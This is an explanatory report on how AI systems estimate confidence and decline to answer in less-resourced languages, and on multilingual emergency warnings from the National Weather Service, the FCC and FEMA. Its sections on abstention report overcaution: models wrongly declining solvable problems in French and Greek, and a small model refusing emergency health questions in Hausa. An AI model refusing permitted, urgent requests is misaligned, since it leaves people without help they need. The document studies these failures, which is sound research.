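| Token-level uncertainty | The system reads the probability the model gave each token it wrote | A wrong word can be a very likely one |
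| Quality estimation | A second program, usually trained on human ratings, scores the translation against its source | Few ratings exist in less-resourced languages |
| Back-translation | Someone compares the original with the text translated back | The return translation can repair an error |

The system answers when the signal is above a cut-off and otherwise declines. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage, the share of requests it answers.

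Researchers often grade a confidence signal by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A well-calibrated model can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 80% of its Somali pages right and reports 80% confidence on every page, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly but doesn't help identify which pages are wrong.

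A separate program can easily check whether the output is in the right language, without a confidence score. Asking the model is less reliable. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) reports that models' stated language support includes languages they can't reliably identify, and that they produce text in the wrong language even when the instructions allow them to refuse.

### Asking a model to review its own answer

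Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, were the first to study abstention across many languages. They began with methods that worked in English, such as asking the model how confident it was. With Aya-13B, an open multilingual model, asking for confidence led to the right decision to answer or abstain on 61% of exam-style questions in well-resourced languages, but only 49% in seven less-resourced ones, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali. In those seven, the model gave the same confidence score, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

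Their own method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes a paragraph on whether the answer is correct in each of three languages related to the language of the question.
3. It reads the three reviews and judges the answer true or false. If the verdict is false, the system abstains.

Reviewing an answer in related languages is meant to bring out information that a model may give in Hindi but leave out in Nepali. These reviews contradicted each other more often than reviews in a single language did, and the final decisions were most accurate when the reviews conflicted.

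In *CausalAbstain*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the reviews can be wrong too, and tried to use them only when they matter. Their system asks the model for a verdict three times without reviews and three times with reviews in each language. It then measures how far the verdicts without reviews are from an even split. If the reviews in any language move the verdicts by more than that distance, the system takes a majority vote over all the verdicts with reviews. Otherwise, it ignores the reviews.

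Both teams used general knowledge questions (M-MMLU) and common-sense questions (M-Hellaswag) that others had machine-translated from English. Abstain accuracy is the share of questions on which the system kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. In the table, the first number in each cell is for general knowledge and the second for common sense. Sun's better-resourced group also includes medium-resource languages, so the two teams' scores can't be compared directly.

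| Study | Model | Better-resourced languages | Less-resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.79, 0.72 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Feng and colleagues | Aya-13B | 0.63, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.58 |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Sun and colleagues | ChatGPT | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.56, 0.53 |
| Sun and colleagues | Aya-13B | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.63 |

With GPT-4o, *CausalAbstain* beat the earlier method by 1.3 points on general knowledge and 2.4 on common sense, averaged over eight languages. Comparing distances may contribute little to that gain. If the verdicts favor keeping the answer without reviews but withholding it with them, the reviews have moved the verdicts past the even split. That move is always larger than the first distance, so the system follows the reviews. If both sets of verdicts agree, the choice between them doesn't matter. The published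 rule should therefore give the same result as always following the reviews. However, Sun and colleagues report that always following them scored 0.6 to 2.3 points lower, which could be due to chance or a detail of the software.

A hospital can't avoid the problem by deciding in English whether a model should answer a question and applying that decision to Somali. Feng and colleagues compared which questions a model declined when asked the same ones in different languages. The decisions overlapped in 70.5% of cases among three well-resourced languages and 48.4% among three less-resourced ones.

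When a second model, Aya-13B, wrote the reviews of GPT-4's answers, accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.72 in the less-resourced languages but fell in the well-resourced ones. With three review languages, *CausalAbstain* makes about 22 requests to the model per question, which would cost less than ten cents at the prices Rutunda and colleagues paid in Rwanda. In an emergency, the delay could matter more than the cost.

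More recent work on abstention has often left out languages other than English. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) covers training models to abstain, but only in English. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a pattern inside two small models that controls whether they abstain. Nobody has yet tested whether the pattern exists in other languages.

### Why accuracy near 0.5 is little use in medicine

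Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 60 right. The table shows what patients would see under different abstention rules, assuming each rule keeps right answers at the same rate as it withholds wrong ones.

| Rule | Abstain accuracy | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Wrong share of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Decide correctly 75% of the time | 0.75 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
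| Decide correctly 95% of the time | 0.95 | 57 | 2 | 3% |

At 0.5, half the patients get no answer and the rest face the same risk as before. Even at 0.75, roughly GPT-4o's level, nearly one in five displayed answers is wrong.

A higher score can also mislead. If the model gets only 20 of the 100 questions right, a system that refuses everything scores 0.80 without helping anyone. A system that never refuses also scores 0.80 if the model gets 80 right. An abstention method is therefore useful only if it beats both policies. Abstain accuracy also weighs a missed error and a needless refusal equally, while the threshold formula gives them different weights.

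The models in these two studies are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better. But the questions were multiple-choice, and it is easier to decide whether to trust a selected option than a full page of Somali text.

### Confidence outside English

Part of the problem comes from training models to follow instructions. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, gave three small models this training and tested them in up to 42 languages. The models became more confident even in languages missing from the training data. In Yoruba, their confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same.

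For Gemma2-2B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 5 percentage points to 32 after training on one dataset. With label smoothing, which trains a model toward slightly less than full certainty, the gap was only 4 points and accuracy barely changed. Label smoothing required no extra data in the less-resourced languages, so developers could use it now, but a hospital that rents a finished model can't because the method is applied during training.

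*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine signals of uncertainty in 22 languages. Token probabilities worked better in smaller models, and stated confidence worked better in larger ones. When the models reasoned in English about questions in less-resourced languages, the gap in reliability with well-resourced languages closed. This suggests that the models understood the questions well enough and had more trouble writing in the language. A hospital could have a model reason in English when checking a Somali page, but the page itself would still have to be in Somali.

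In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then rated its confidence. The ratings became much more useful when the model had to reason at length before answering. Sampling many answers and measuring how much their meanings varied was a reliable way to estimate uncertainty without the long reasoning.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a small formula that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained one on French alone and applied it to other languages. On one set of questions, its AUROC with Qwen3 8B was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. Probes generally did worse in languages less similar to the one they were trained on. None of the six languages in the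 study was less-resourced, so a Somali hospital page would be a much harder test.

*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) found that confidence based on a model's output probabilities became less reliable when data was scarce or the text was unfamiliar. Monte Carlo dropout remained more reliable. It runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. The task was to tell complex sentences from simple ones, which is very different from medical work. The method also doesn't work on a model that a hospital can reach only through a company's website.

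A model's answers can also agree across languages and still be wrong. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tested how models rated the urgency of women's health questions in English, French and Arabic. After training on multilingual data, one model gave the same rating in French and Arabic 99.1% of the time because it rated nearly every case routine. In each language, that included about 173 of the 174 cases where the woman should have seen a doctor. A system that treated agreement between French and Arabic as a sign of safety would have approved nearly all of those errors.

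### The May 2026 study of diagnostic safety

*Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, published in May 2026, tested these ideas on clinical work in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian. The models generally did worse in the languages with less data. Accuracy in diagnosing glaucoma fell from 50.7% to 32.7%, and the share of intensive care measurements that models extracted correctly fell from 100% to 48.5%.

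The researchers measured confidence by perplexity, which summarizes how unlikely a model's words were under its own predictions. If a text has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ), and a lower value means more confidence. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.41 to 0.66 for flagging errors. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to look more confident than right ones, so a hospital that refused the least confident answers would have made things worse.

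One likely reason is that perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, so a single improbable token barely changes it. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.95, for a perplexity of 1.05. If one of those tokens is a dose to which the model gave a probability of only 0.05, the perplexity rises only to 1.07.

The researchers also built an open-source toolkit that tracks uncertainty token by token. With it, they found that the models' reasoning was least stable between 40% and 70% of the way through, which can help a reviewer decide where to look. Before using this instability as a reason to refuse requests, though, a hospital would need to know how often it also occurs there when the answer is correct.

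Routing the task through translation consistently restored performance. But physicians edited 148 of the 150 records (98.7%) that AI had produced from 50 conversations, so a per-request check would have had almost no good records to let through. The edits were heavier for records routed through Thai (59.0%) than through English (50.7%).

### Helping someone judge a translation they can't read

A checker can compare a translation with its English source, an advantage that an answer to a medical question doesn't offer. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two ways of making this comparison with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The researchers chose 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, including many likely to cause errors, and translated them with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians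 judged how accurate and how dangerous each translation was.

The 65 physicians then decided, at first without help, whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Afterwards, 30 of them saw a label from a quality estimation program, such as one marking the translation as consistent with the source, and the other 35 saw a back-translation.

The labels improved the physicians' decisions overall. Their average score, which rewarded correct decisions and penalized confident mistakes, rose from 11.2 to 19.6. The back-translation group barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. But back-translation was much better at exposing the dangerous sentences:

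| English instruction | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with a quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart two seizure medicines and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics at the stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

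The quality estimation program contributed to those mistakes. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, it labeled two as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the meaning, and gave only two its worst label. Even so, the physicians rated their confidence in the program at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for Google Translate in the back-translation group.

Physicians shown quality labels did better on the good translations, and those shown back-translations did better on the bad ones. Back-translations probably made physicians more suspicious in general, so they withheld more good translations. Withholding some good translations to catch more bad ones is reasonable when the sentence gives a dose, but not when it gives directions to the clinic.

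The researchers told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions aloud, which may have made them more willing to share a flawed page. Chinese also has good machine translation in both directions. Mehandru and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to languages that are scarce in the training data.

A better check would point the reader to the facts that matter. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) had a language model write questions about the English source, then answer each one twice, from the source and from the back-translation. Suppose the source says to apply a cream once a day. The question "How often should you apply the cream?" would get "once a day" from the source and "eleven times a day" from the back-translation if the translation had the error Gaunt described. The reader doesn't have to spot the difference in a long paragraph.

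The overall score is the average overlap between the two sets of answers. On COVID-19 texts in Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, it was 0.82 when GPT-4o had added only spelling mistakes to the translation and 0.50 when it had changed the meaning. The method also did well on natural errors, though in better-resourced languages. A hospital shouldn't rely on the average, because it could stay high when nine answers match and the tenth differs because of a wrong dose. The hospital could instead withhold any page on which the answers about a dose differ.

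The study closest to a replication of the physician experiment used members of the public. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 translated COVID-19 sentences, half of which were safe, were safe to pass on to a neighbor. Participants decided first without help, then with one of four aids: highlighted errors, a written assessment by a language model, a back-translation, or a table of questions and answers like the one in *AskQE*.

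Every aid except highlighting improved participants' decisions, and the table helped most. Highlights and written assessments more often led them to abandon a correct decision. Participants still recognized good translations more easily than bad ones, a serious limitation when the purpose is to catch errors. The errors were again artificial, and participants weren't making these decisions while tired from a hospital shift.

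### One cut-off for every language

A single confidence cut-off can treat languages very differently if the same score corresponds to different accuracy in each. Suppose a hospital shows a page only when the system is at least 70% confident. The numbers below are invented, and each row covers 100 pages.

| Language | Good pages | Reported confidence | Pages shown | Bad pages among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
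| Spanish | 90 | Usually above 70% for good pages and below for bad ones | 83 | 2 |
| Somali, too confident | 60 | 80% for every page | 100 | 40 |
| Somali, too cautious | 60 | 50% for every page | 0 | 0 |
| Somali, too confident but in the right order | 60 | 90–95% for good pages, 75–85% for bad ones | 100 | 40 |

Somali families get either every error or no translations at all. In the last row, a separate Somali cut-off of 88% would show all 60 good pages and none of the bad ones. No cut-off can separate good pages from bad ones in the two rows where every page gets the same number.

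To find out which case it is in, the hospital needs Somali pages that qualified readers have already judged. After choosing a cut-off, the hospital should test it on new pages. To show an error rate below 1%, it needs 300 accepted pages, all without errors. If the system accepts 60% of pages, the hospital has to run about 500 through it to get that many. Reading some of the refused pages too would show how many good translations families are losing.

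Jones and colleagues found in tests that abstention can widen the gap between groups. They explain this with a signed score, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus that confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with scores closest to zero. If most of a group's scores are well above zero, this mainly removes doubtful answers and leaves correct ones. If the group's scores are centered below zero, the remaining answers are mostly confident mistakes.

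Suppose a model's scores in English and Somali follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is right 90% of the time in English and 40% in Somali. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, it answers 62% of the English requests and only 33% of the Somali ones. Its accuracy on the requests it answers rises to 98% in English but falls to 32% in Somali.

Jones and colleagues also compared real models with an imaginary system that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its refusals without regard to group. The worst-served group would have done better with the imaginary system. One example was a model for detecting fluid around the lungs on X-rays. It had learned to rely on the chest tubes that doctors use to treat the condition, so it did badly on patients without tubes, who were most likely to need a diagnosis.

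Models also appear to refuse more good requests in some languages than in others. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) compared English, French and Greek versions of math problems, some of which had no solution. When a prompt warned that a problem might be unsolvable, multilingual models recognized the impossible ones about equally well in all three languages, but they wrongly declined more of the solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. A model adapted to Greek declined most in Greek, where its wrongful refusals were also concentrated. Extra training in a language can therefore make a model decline more often without making it much better at identifying which problems to decline.

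In an emergency, a needless refusal can be as dangerous as a wrong answer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. On a scale from −1 for a harmful answer to 2 for a correct one, five small models that can run offline averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading model from Google scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. The test included only 128 responses, but the gap between the small models and Google's was large.

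The two Hausa speakers who rated the answers often disagreed about harm, mostly over garbled or evasive replies to emergencies, such as a child with malaria who could no longer drink. One rater counted such a reply as harmful because the family wouldn't learn that the child needed urgent care, while the other considered only what the reply contained. The researchers counted these replies as harmful. One of the small models typically refused in Hausa, which seemed cautious but counted as harmful in emergencies under this rule. An abstention system should therefore detect emergencies separately and, when it can't answer safely, give the family a pre-translated message telling them to get help at once.

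## Sending emergency warnings in many languages

US agencies warn people who don't read English in different ways. The National Weather Service, which issues official forecasts and storm warnings, translates some of them with AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, chose messages that professionals translate in advance for emergency alerts on phones, and decided against machine translation.

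The AI can translate almost any forecast in minutes, but the translations are hard to find, and the project's advertised accuracy figure doesn't cover warnings that nobody has checked. The fixed messages use reviewed wording and will appear directly on people's phones. But they cover only 18 kinds of alert in 13 languages and American Sign Language, and phone companies don't have to support them until June 2028.

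### Why a literal translation can fail

In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, a Texas town where many people spoke only Spanish. The town's one Spanish-language radio station had broadcast the Weather Service's warning. Yoksoulian (2026) writes in a University of Illinois news article that the literal translation failed because "warning" has no Spanish equivalent.

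Spanish does have words for a warning, and the Weather Service's New Orleans office now uses one of them, "advertencia". The translation probably lost the technical meaning. To the Weather Service, a tornado "watch" means that a tornado could form, and a "warning" means that one is coming or already there. A Spanish word that can also mean "notice" blurs that distinction, so listeners could have understood every word and still not known that they had to take shelter at once.

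Nobody can tell how many people a better translation would have saved. The tornado was rated F4, the second-highest level on the scale, so it could have hurt even people who took shelter.

An AI could repeat this mistake in flawless Spanish, and a checker who compared the two texts word by word would miss it, so someone has to know what listeners will think they are being told to do.

### How the Weather Service translates a forecast

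Bilingual forecasters used to translate by hand on top of their normal work, and a single hurricane advisory could take them an hour. The Weather Service began its AI project in 2021 and, after trying a Google tool, chose the translation company LILT. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, describe a nine-month trial at the forecast office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, whose staff had translated weather products for over three decades. The process has three steps:

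1. LILT's system fills in every sentence that exactly matches one a person has already approved.
2. The AI drafts the remaining sentences and a forecaster corrects them. After each correction, the AI reconsiders the rest of the sentence.
3. A second person reviews the translation, and the AI learns from the approved sentences.

| Text | By hand | With AI, 2022 | With AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical weather outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
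| Public hurricane advisory | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes |

Much of the saving came from the first step, because forecasters only had to work on sentences that nobody had translated before. The AI system is therefore partly a collection of fixed messages that forecasters build one sentence at a time.

There isn't time for two people to read a tornado warning before it goes out, so the Weather Service can send urgent text straight to the AI, which reuses approved sentences where it can and translates the rest without human review. This takes about a minute, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

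The San Juan office's Spanish didn't suit the whole country. Its forecasters called a thunderstorm a "tronada", a word that Cuban and Mexican speakers didn't recognize, so the agency switched to "tormenta" or "tormenta eléctrica". The office had translated carefully for decades, but before an AI could learn from its work, LILT's linguists had to go through about 44,000 of its translated sentences and remove over 9,000 cases of inconsistent phrasing, outdated terms and similar problems.

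For each language, the Weather Service starts by training the AI on 60,000 to 80,000 words of the agency's own material. That is feasible for Vietnamese, but Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues say that Alaska Native languages are mainly oral and don't have enough written text to build a model.

In December 2025, GAO, the congressional audit office, counted five languages in the National Weather Service's AI translation program. A 2026 poster by Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, instead reports 31 offices delivering warnings in up to 12 languages. Somali is on the weather service's list of ten priority languages, but that doesn't mean Somali speakers already get warnings in Somali.

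### What "above 95%" measures

Yoksoulian quotes Trujillo-Falcón as saying that the system has "accuracy scores above 95%". In the research paper, this figure is LILT's word prediction accuracy, which measures how closely the AI's suggested words match the human translator's edits, not the percentage of warnings translated correctly. Roughly speaking, if a forecaster changes 15 words of a 300-word advisory, the score is 95%. All 15 changes could be stylistic, or one could restore a missing "not" in "do not drive".

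In San Juan, the score rose from an estimated 65% before the AI was trained on weather text to 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023. These results are weak evidence of how well the system would translate a tornado warning into Vietnamese, because the forecasters were working in Spanish on hurricane products, which repeat many stock sentences. Each human correction also helped the AI translate the rest of the sentence. LILT doesn't calculate the score for translations that nobody edits, which are the most likely to reach the public with an error.

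The Weather Service checks the unedited translations by back-translation, using a second AI with no weather training and software that scores the result. One of the paper's own examples shows how this can mislead:

| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation of "Tropical Weather Outlook" | Perspectiva sobre las Condiciones del Tiempo en el Trópico | Aperçu des conditions météorologiques tropicales |
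| AI translation | Identical to the human one | Prévisions météorologiques tropicales |
| Back-translation | Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics | Tropical weather forecast |
| COMET score, out of 1 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The Spanish translation matches the human translation exactly, yet it scored lower than the French one, which translated "outlook" as "forecast". Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose this example to show how the scores behave, not to grade the system, and very short phrases are hard to score. But staff who used such scores to choose which translations to inspect could review a good one and skip a worse one.

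Readers can also rate each translation with a thumbs up or down, and human reviewers correct the ones that get a thumbs down. This helps with obvious nonsense but much less with omissions. A disclaimer tells readers that the translation may contain errors and omissions and that the English text is the authorized version, but this doesn't help someone who can't read English.

A platform can garble even a correct translation after the agency publishes it. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a Spanish post from the National Hurricane Center into English and rendered the correct Spanish term for "storm surge" as "cyclonic dizziness". This confused English speakers who saw the post in their feeds.

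### The April 2025 pause and the missing goals

On April 1, 2025, the Weather Service announced that it had paused its automated translations because its contract with LILT had lapsed. Eos (2025) reports that the agency announced a new contract on April 24 and expected to resume translations by the end of April 28. The pause affected all five languages for nearly four weeks and was unrelated to the quality of the AI's translations.

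The new contract was worth $600,000 a year, down from about $1 million, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). The agency couldn't start developing models for more languages before April 2026, and had limited ability to improve the ones it had. Its officials told auditors they hadn't requested money for the project in the 2026 fiscal year, because they were waiting for guidance on President Trump's order making English the official language. Meanwhile, the Justice Department was telling agencies to cut "non-essential" multilingual services and to use AI to make translation cheaper.

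GAO's audit, published in January 2026, found that the Weather Service hadn't documented measurable goals for the project or the resources it needed. GAO recommended a new plan with goals and deadlines, and the Weather Service's parent agency agreed.

Without goals, the agency can report that it is translating more text but cannot show that people are safer. Useful goals would cover the share of Vietnamese tornado warnings with a dangerous error, the delay between the English and Vietnamese versions, and the number of people who open the translation before the storm arrives. Tracking dangerous errors requires the same kind of verification record that a hospital would keep.

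The project's biggest weakness may be its reach, since even a perfect translation doesn't help a family that doesn't know where to find it. Only about a quarter of local forecast offices were taking part in December 2025. MeriTalk reports that the translations weren't on the Weather Service's main website or local forecast pages, so people had to find a separate site and work through several drop-down menus. The agency's older systems for sending text also can't handle Chinese characters or some accented letters.

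### Phone alerts that professionals translate in advance

A wireless emergency alert is a short message that authorities send to phones in a danger area. The Weather Service sends its alerts in English and Spanish, and it uses fixed templates instead of AI for the Spanish ones, partly to avoid characters that phone carriers don't support. According to GAO, state and local governments sent most of their alerts only in English between December 2019 and December 2024, even though these alerts can contain evacuation orders.

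In October 2023, the FCC voted to have translated alert templates stored on phones. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025) sets out the details. When authorities send a template alert about a flash flood, for example, the phone will display the matching text in its owner's language, followed by the English version. There are two templates each for tornadoes and flash floods, and one each for severe thunderstorms, snow squalls, dust storms, hurricanes, storm surges, extreme wind, fires, tsunamis, earthquakes, avalanches, hazardous materials, unsafe tap water, 911 outages and tests.

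The 13 written languages are Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese, Arabic, French, Korean, Russian, Haitian Creole, German, Hindi, Portuguese and Italian. Users can also opt in to a video in American Sign Language. A phone set to any other language, such as Somali, will show only the English alert.

A professional translation service drafted the translations, and the FCC then asked language teachers and community groups to comment. Reviewers recommended changes in seven of the 13 languages, and the FCC made some of them to correct errors and awkward phrasing. Nobody commented on the Arabic, Portuguese or Italian versions, which is weaker evidence of their quality than the approval reviewers gave the Haitian Creole, Hindi and Russian versions.

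Speakers of the 13 languages can still miss warnings in their own language. The FCC's *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023) explains that people must set their phone to the language they want. Someone whose phone came set to English and who never changed it will get the warning in English. Authorities also have to choose to use a template, because the rules require phone companies to support templates but don't require anyone to send them.

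The process has been very slow. The FCC released the translations of these short messages in January 2025, but phone companies' 30-month deadline would start only when the government published them in its official journal, the Federal Register. InsideRadio's *FCC Pressed To Advance Multilingual Alerts Plan* (2025) reports that this still hadn't happened in May. The government published them on December 10, 2025, and the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026) confirms the deadline of June 12, 2028, more than four and a half years after the vote.

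### Why the FCC refused machine translation

In its *Third Report and Order* (2023), the FCC declined to require phones to translate English alerts automatically because many of the organizations it consulted thought the technology wasn't ready. New York's utility regulator wanted human-translated templates until machine translation was "nearly 100% accurate". The US Geological Survey, which issues earthquake alerts, worried that a phone might translate Shoemaker Road into "Camino del Zapatero", a street that doesn't exist.

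The Weather Service had doubts too. It told the FCC that it had found translations of its alerts that could lead people to misunderstand what to do. It was objecting to general translation software on phones, so this doesn't contradict its own AI project, which used a system it had trained on weather text.

A group of state attorneys general cited a study in which accuracy ranged from 94% to 55% depending on the language, according to DoingItLocal's *Attorney General Tong Joins Coalition to Expand Language Access* (2023). Those figures match the test of hospital phrases by Taira and colleagues. That test was reasonable evidence that quality varies by language, but it used a system from 2019–20, and the 55% was for Armenian, which isn't one of the FCC's 13 languages. It is a poor guide to how well a 2026 model would translate a flood alert into Korean.

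AT&T and an Oregon alert committee argued that machine translation was ready or nearly ready. The FCC acknowledged that it could eventually allow more specific alerts in far more languages, and said it would keep examining the technology.

Templates are the better choice for a tornado alert in Vietnamese. Professionals can translate the message once and check it without time pressure, so there is no reason to accept an AI's errors. Requiring "nearly 100%" accuracy is much harder to defend for an evacuation order in Somali when no template exists and a family would otherwise see only English. The reasoning in the threshold formula suggests that an AI translator with a noticeable error rate could still leave that family better off.

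There are good reasons to be stricter with alerts than with discharge pages, though. A mistake in a discharge page affects one family, but a mistake in an alert could reach every Somali speaker in a county within seconds, and sending people toward a fire is far worse than telling them nothing. Showing the English underneath would reduce the danger a little, because a neighbor or an older child could compare the two.

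### What fixed text cannot say

An alert sender can fill in four blanks in a template: the agency's name, the place, the time the danger should end, and a web link. The phone won't translate these entries. The FCC concluded that translating them wasn't technically feasible yet and could confuse people, especially in languages that read from right to left or have a different grammar. An Arabic speaker could therefore receive an Arabic instruction to leave, with the place name in English.

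A template would leave out some of what Maui County included in its evacuation alert during the August 2023 wildfires. The alert, reproduced in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Comment* (2024), named the neighborhood, told people to take their family and pets, gave the location of an open shelter, and warned of difficult driving conditions. The fire template could name the neighborhood and tell people to leave, but the shelter's location would have to go behind the link, which is little use if the network is down or the page is in English.

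The FCC also considered general templates for "evacuate" and "shelter in place", then dropped them. It agreed with commenters that an unexplained order to leave could cause panic, and that people are less likely to follow one. Alerts about missing children and active shooters posed a similar problem, because they are useful only with details such as a description of the child or the location of the attack.

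New York City's pre-translated alerts have the same weakness. The thunderstorm message on NYC Emergency Management's *Notify NYC* announces a watch for "all or part of New York City" and sends readers to a website or phone line for the place and time. The city can translate this wording in advance because it is true of any thunderstorm watch there, but a family in Queens can't tell from it whether the storm is coming their way.

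Templates still cover most of the alerts authorities send. Of the 8,316 phone alerts in 2022, 6,087 (73%) were tests or belonged to one of the eight weather types that the FCC first identified as common. Some of the other 27% would fit the templates it added for emergencies such as fires and chemical leaks. But many local alerts that tell people exactly where to go don't fit any template. In MSU Denver's *Lives at risk without translated storm and fire alerts, experts warn*, Maria Akrabova, a professor of Spanish, says English-only alerts left residents unaware of evacuation orders during hurricanes Katrina and Harvey and several wildfires.

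A local official who needs to say something outside the templates may turn to a chatbot. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but that experts think many already do. In October 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's inaccurate graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring high winds. The error didn't involve translation, but an official under the same pressure could easily paste an evacuation order into a chatbot and ask for a Somali version, without the vocabulary work or checks that the Weather Service built into its system. Giving local agencies a verified tool would probably be safer than relying on a ban that staff ignore.

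### Choosing the languages

The FCC and the Weather Service choose languages by different rules, and as a result Somali is on the Weather Service's list but not the FCC's. The FCC took the 13 most widely spoken languages after English. The Weather Service set its priorities by need, choosing languages with at least 200,000 speakers who have limited English and who make up more than 35% of everyone who speaks the language. Its other nine priority languages are all on the FCC's list, which also includes German, Italian, Hindi and Tagalog, though these four don't meet the Weather Service's test.

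The Port of Seattle and other organizations asked the FCC to add Somali and other languages, such as Amharic, Tigrinya, Burmese and Swahili. The FCC declined to add any for now, because commenters had given it no principle for choosing some languages over others. This isn't a strong reason, because the FCC's own document describes the Weather Service's rule, although the Weather Service didn't ask the FCC to adopt it. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either, since in 2023 the FCC expected adding more languages to have a negligible cost once the system was working.

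According to the FCC's figures, about 78% of Americans primarily speak English, 13.5% Spanish and 5% one of the other 12 written languages with templates. That leaves roughly 3.5%, or more than 10 million people, whose main language has no template. Many of them also understand English, but those who don't will get the same alerts in 2028 as they do now.

### The Alaska translations of 2022

People can also produce useless translations. After a storm fueled by Typhoon Merbok hit Alaska's west coast in September 2022, FEMA, the federal disaster agency, hired the California company Accent on Languages to translate information about financial aid into two Alaska Native languages, Yugtun and Iñupiaq. About 10,000 people in the region speak Yugtun, the Central Yup'ik dialect, and about 3,000 farther north speak Iñupiaq.

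High Country News reported that the company delivered nonsense. More than half a dozen documents meant to be in Yugtun consisted of jumbled phrases from a book of folklore collected in the Russian Far East over 80 years earlier. The Iñupiaq pamphlet used the letters of Inuktitut, a language of northeastern Canada, and at least two Inuktitut speakers couldn't make sense of it either.

FEMA didn't catch the problem before the documents went out, though one competent reader could have. Journalists at KYUK, a local public radio station, tried to read the documents and reported that they were gibberish. Gary Holton, a linguist who knew the Russian texts, said it took less than 30 seconds to see that whole forms had been copied.

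There is no evidence that AI was involved. The text was copied word for word from an old book, which suggests that a person did it, since a translation model would more likely have invented words or written its own faulty Yugtun. The case shows that a human translator's name on a document doesn't guarantee an accurate translation, and that an agency needs a second reader whether a person or a machine did the translating.

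Accent on Languages refunded $3,385, the amount it had billed for the two languages, and FEMA ended the contract in January 2023. FEMA told High Country News in 2025 that it now hires only Alaska-based companies for Alaska Native languages, gives priority to those in the disaster area, and requires a second review of every translation. These changes are sensible, and the second review matters most because even a local company can make mistakes.

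The federal Election Assistance Commission had the same problem as FEMA. Its Yugtun voter registration form was actually in Siberian Yupik, a related language with a tenth as many speakers. An official who checked only that the form was in "Yupik" would have approved it.

### Typhoon Halong and control over language data

In October 2025, the remnants of Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people in the same part of Alaska and killed at least one. The day before the government declared a disaster, Prisma International, a Minneapolis company that had often worked for FEMA, advertised for translators of Yup'ik, Iñupiaq and other Alaska Native languages. The company promotes a combination of AI and human expertise on its website, and it said in the advertisement that translators would use a "Computer-Assisted Translation" tool.

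It's unclear whether AI translated anything for the survivors. FEMA wouldn't say whether it planned to hire Prisma in Alaska, and the company didn't answer reporters' questions. Many computer-assisted translation tools just store past translations and glossaries. Prisma also lets clients choose to use only human translators.

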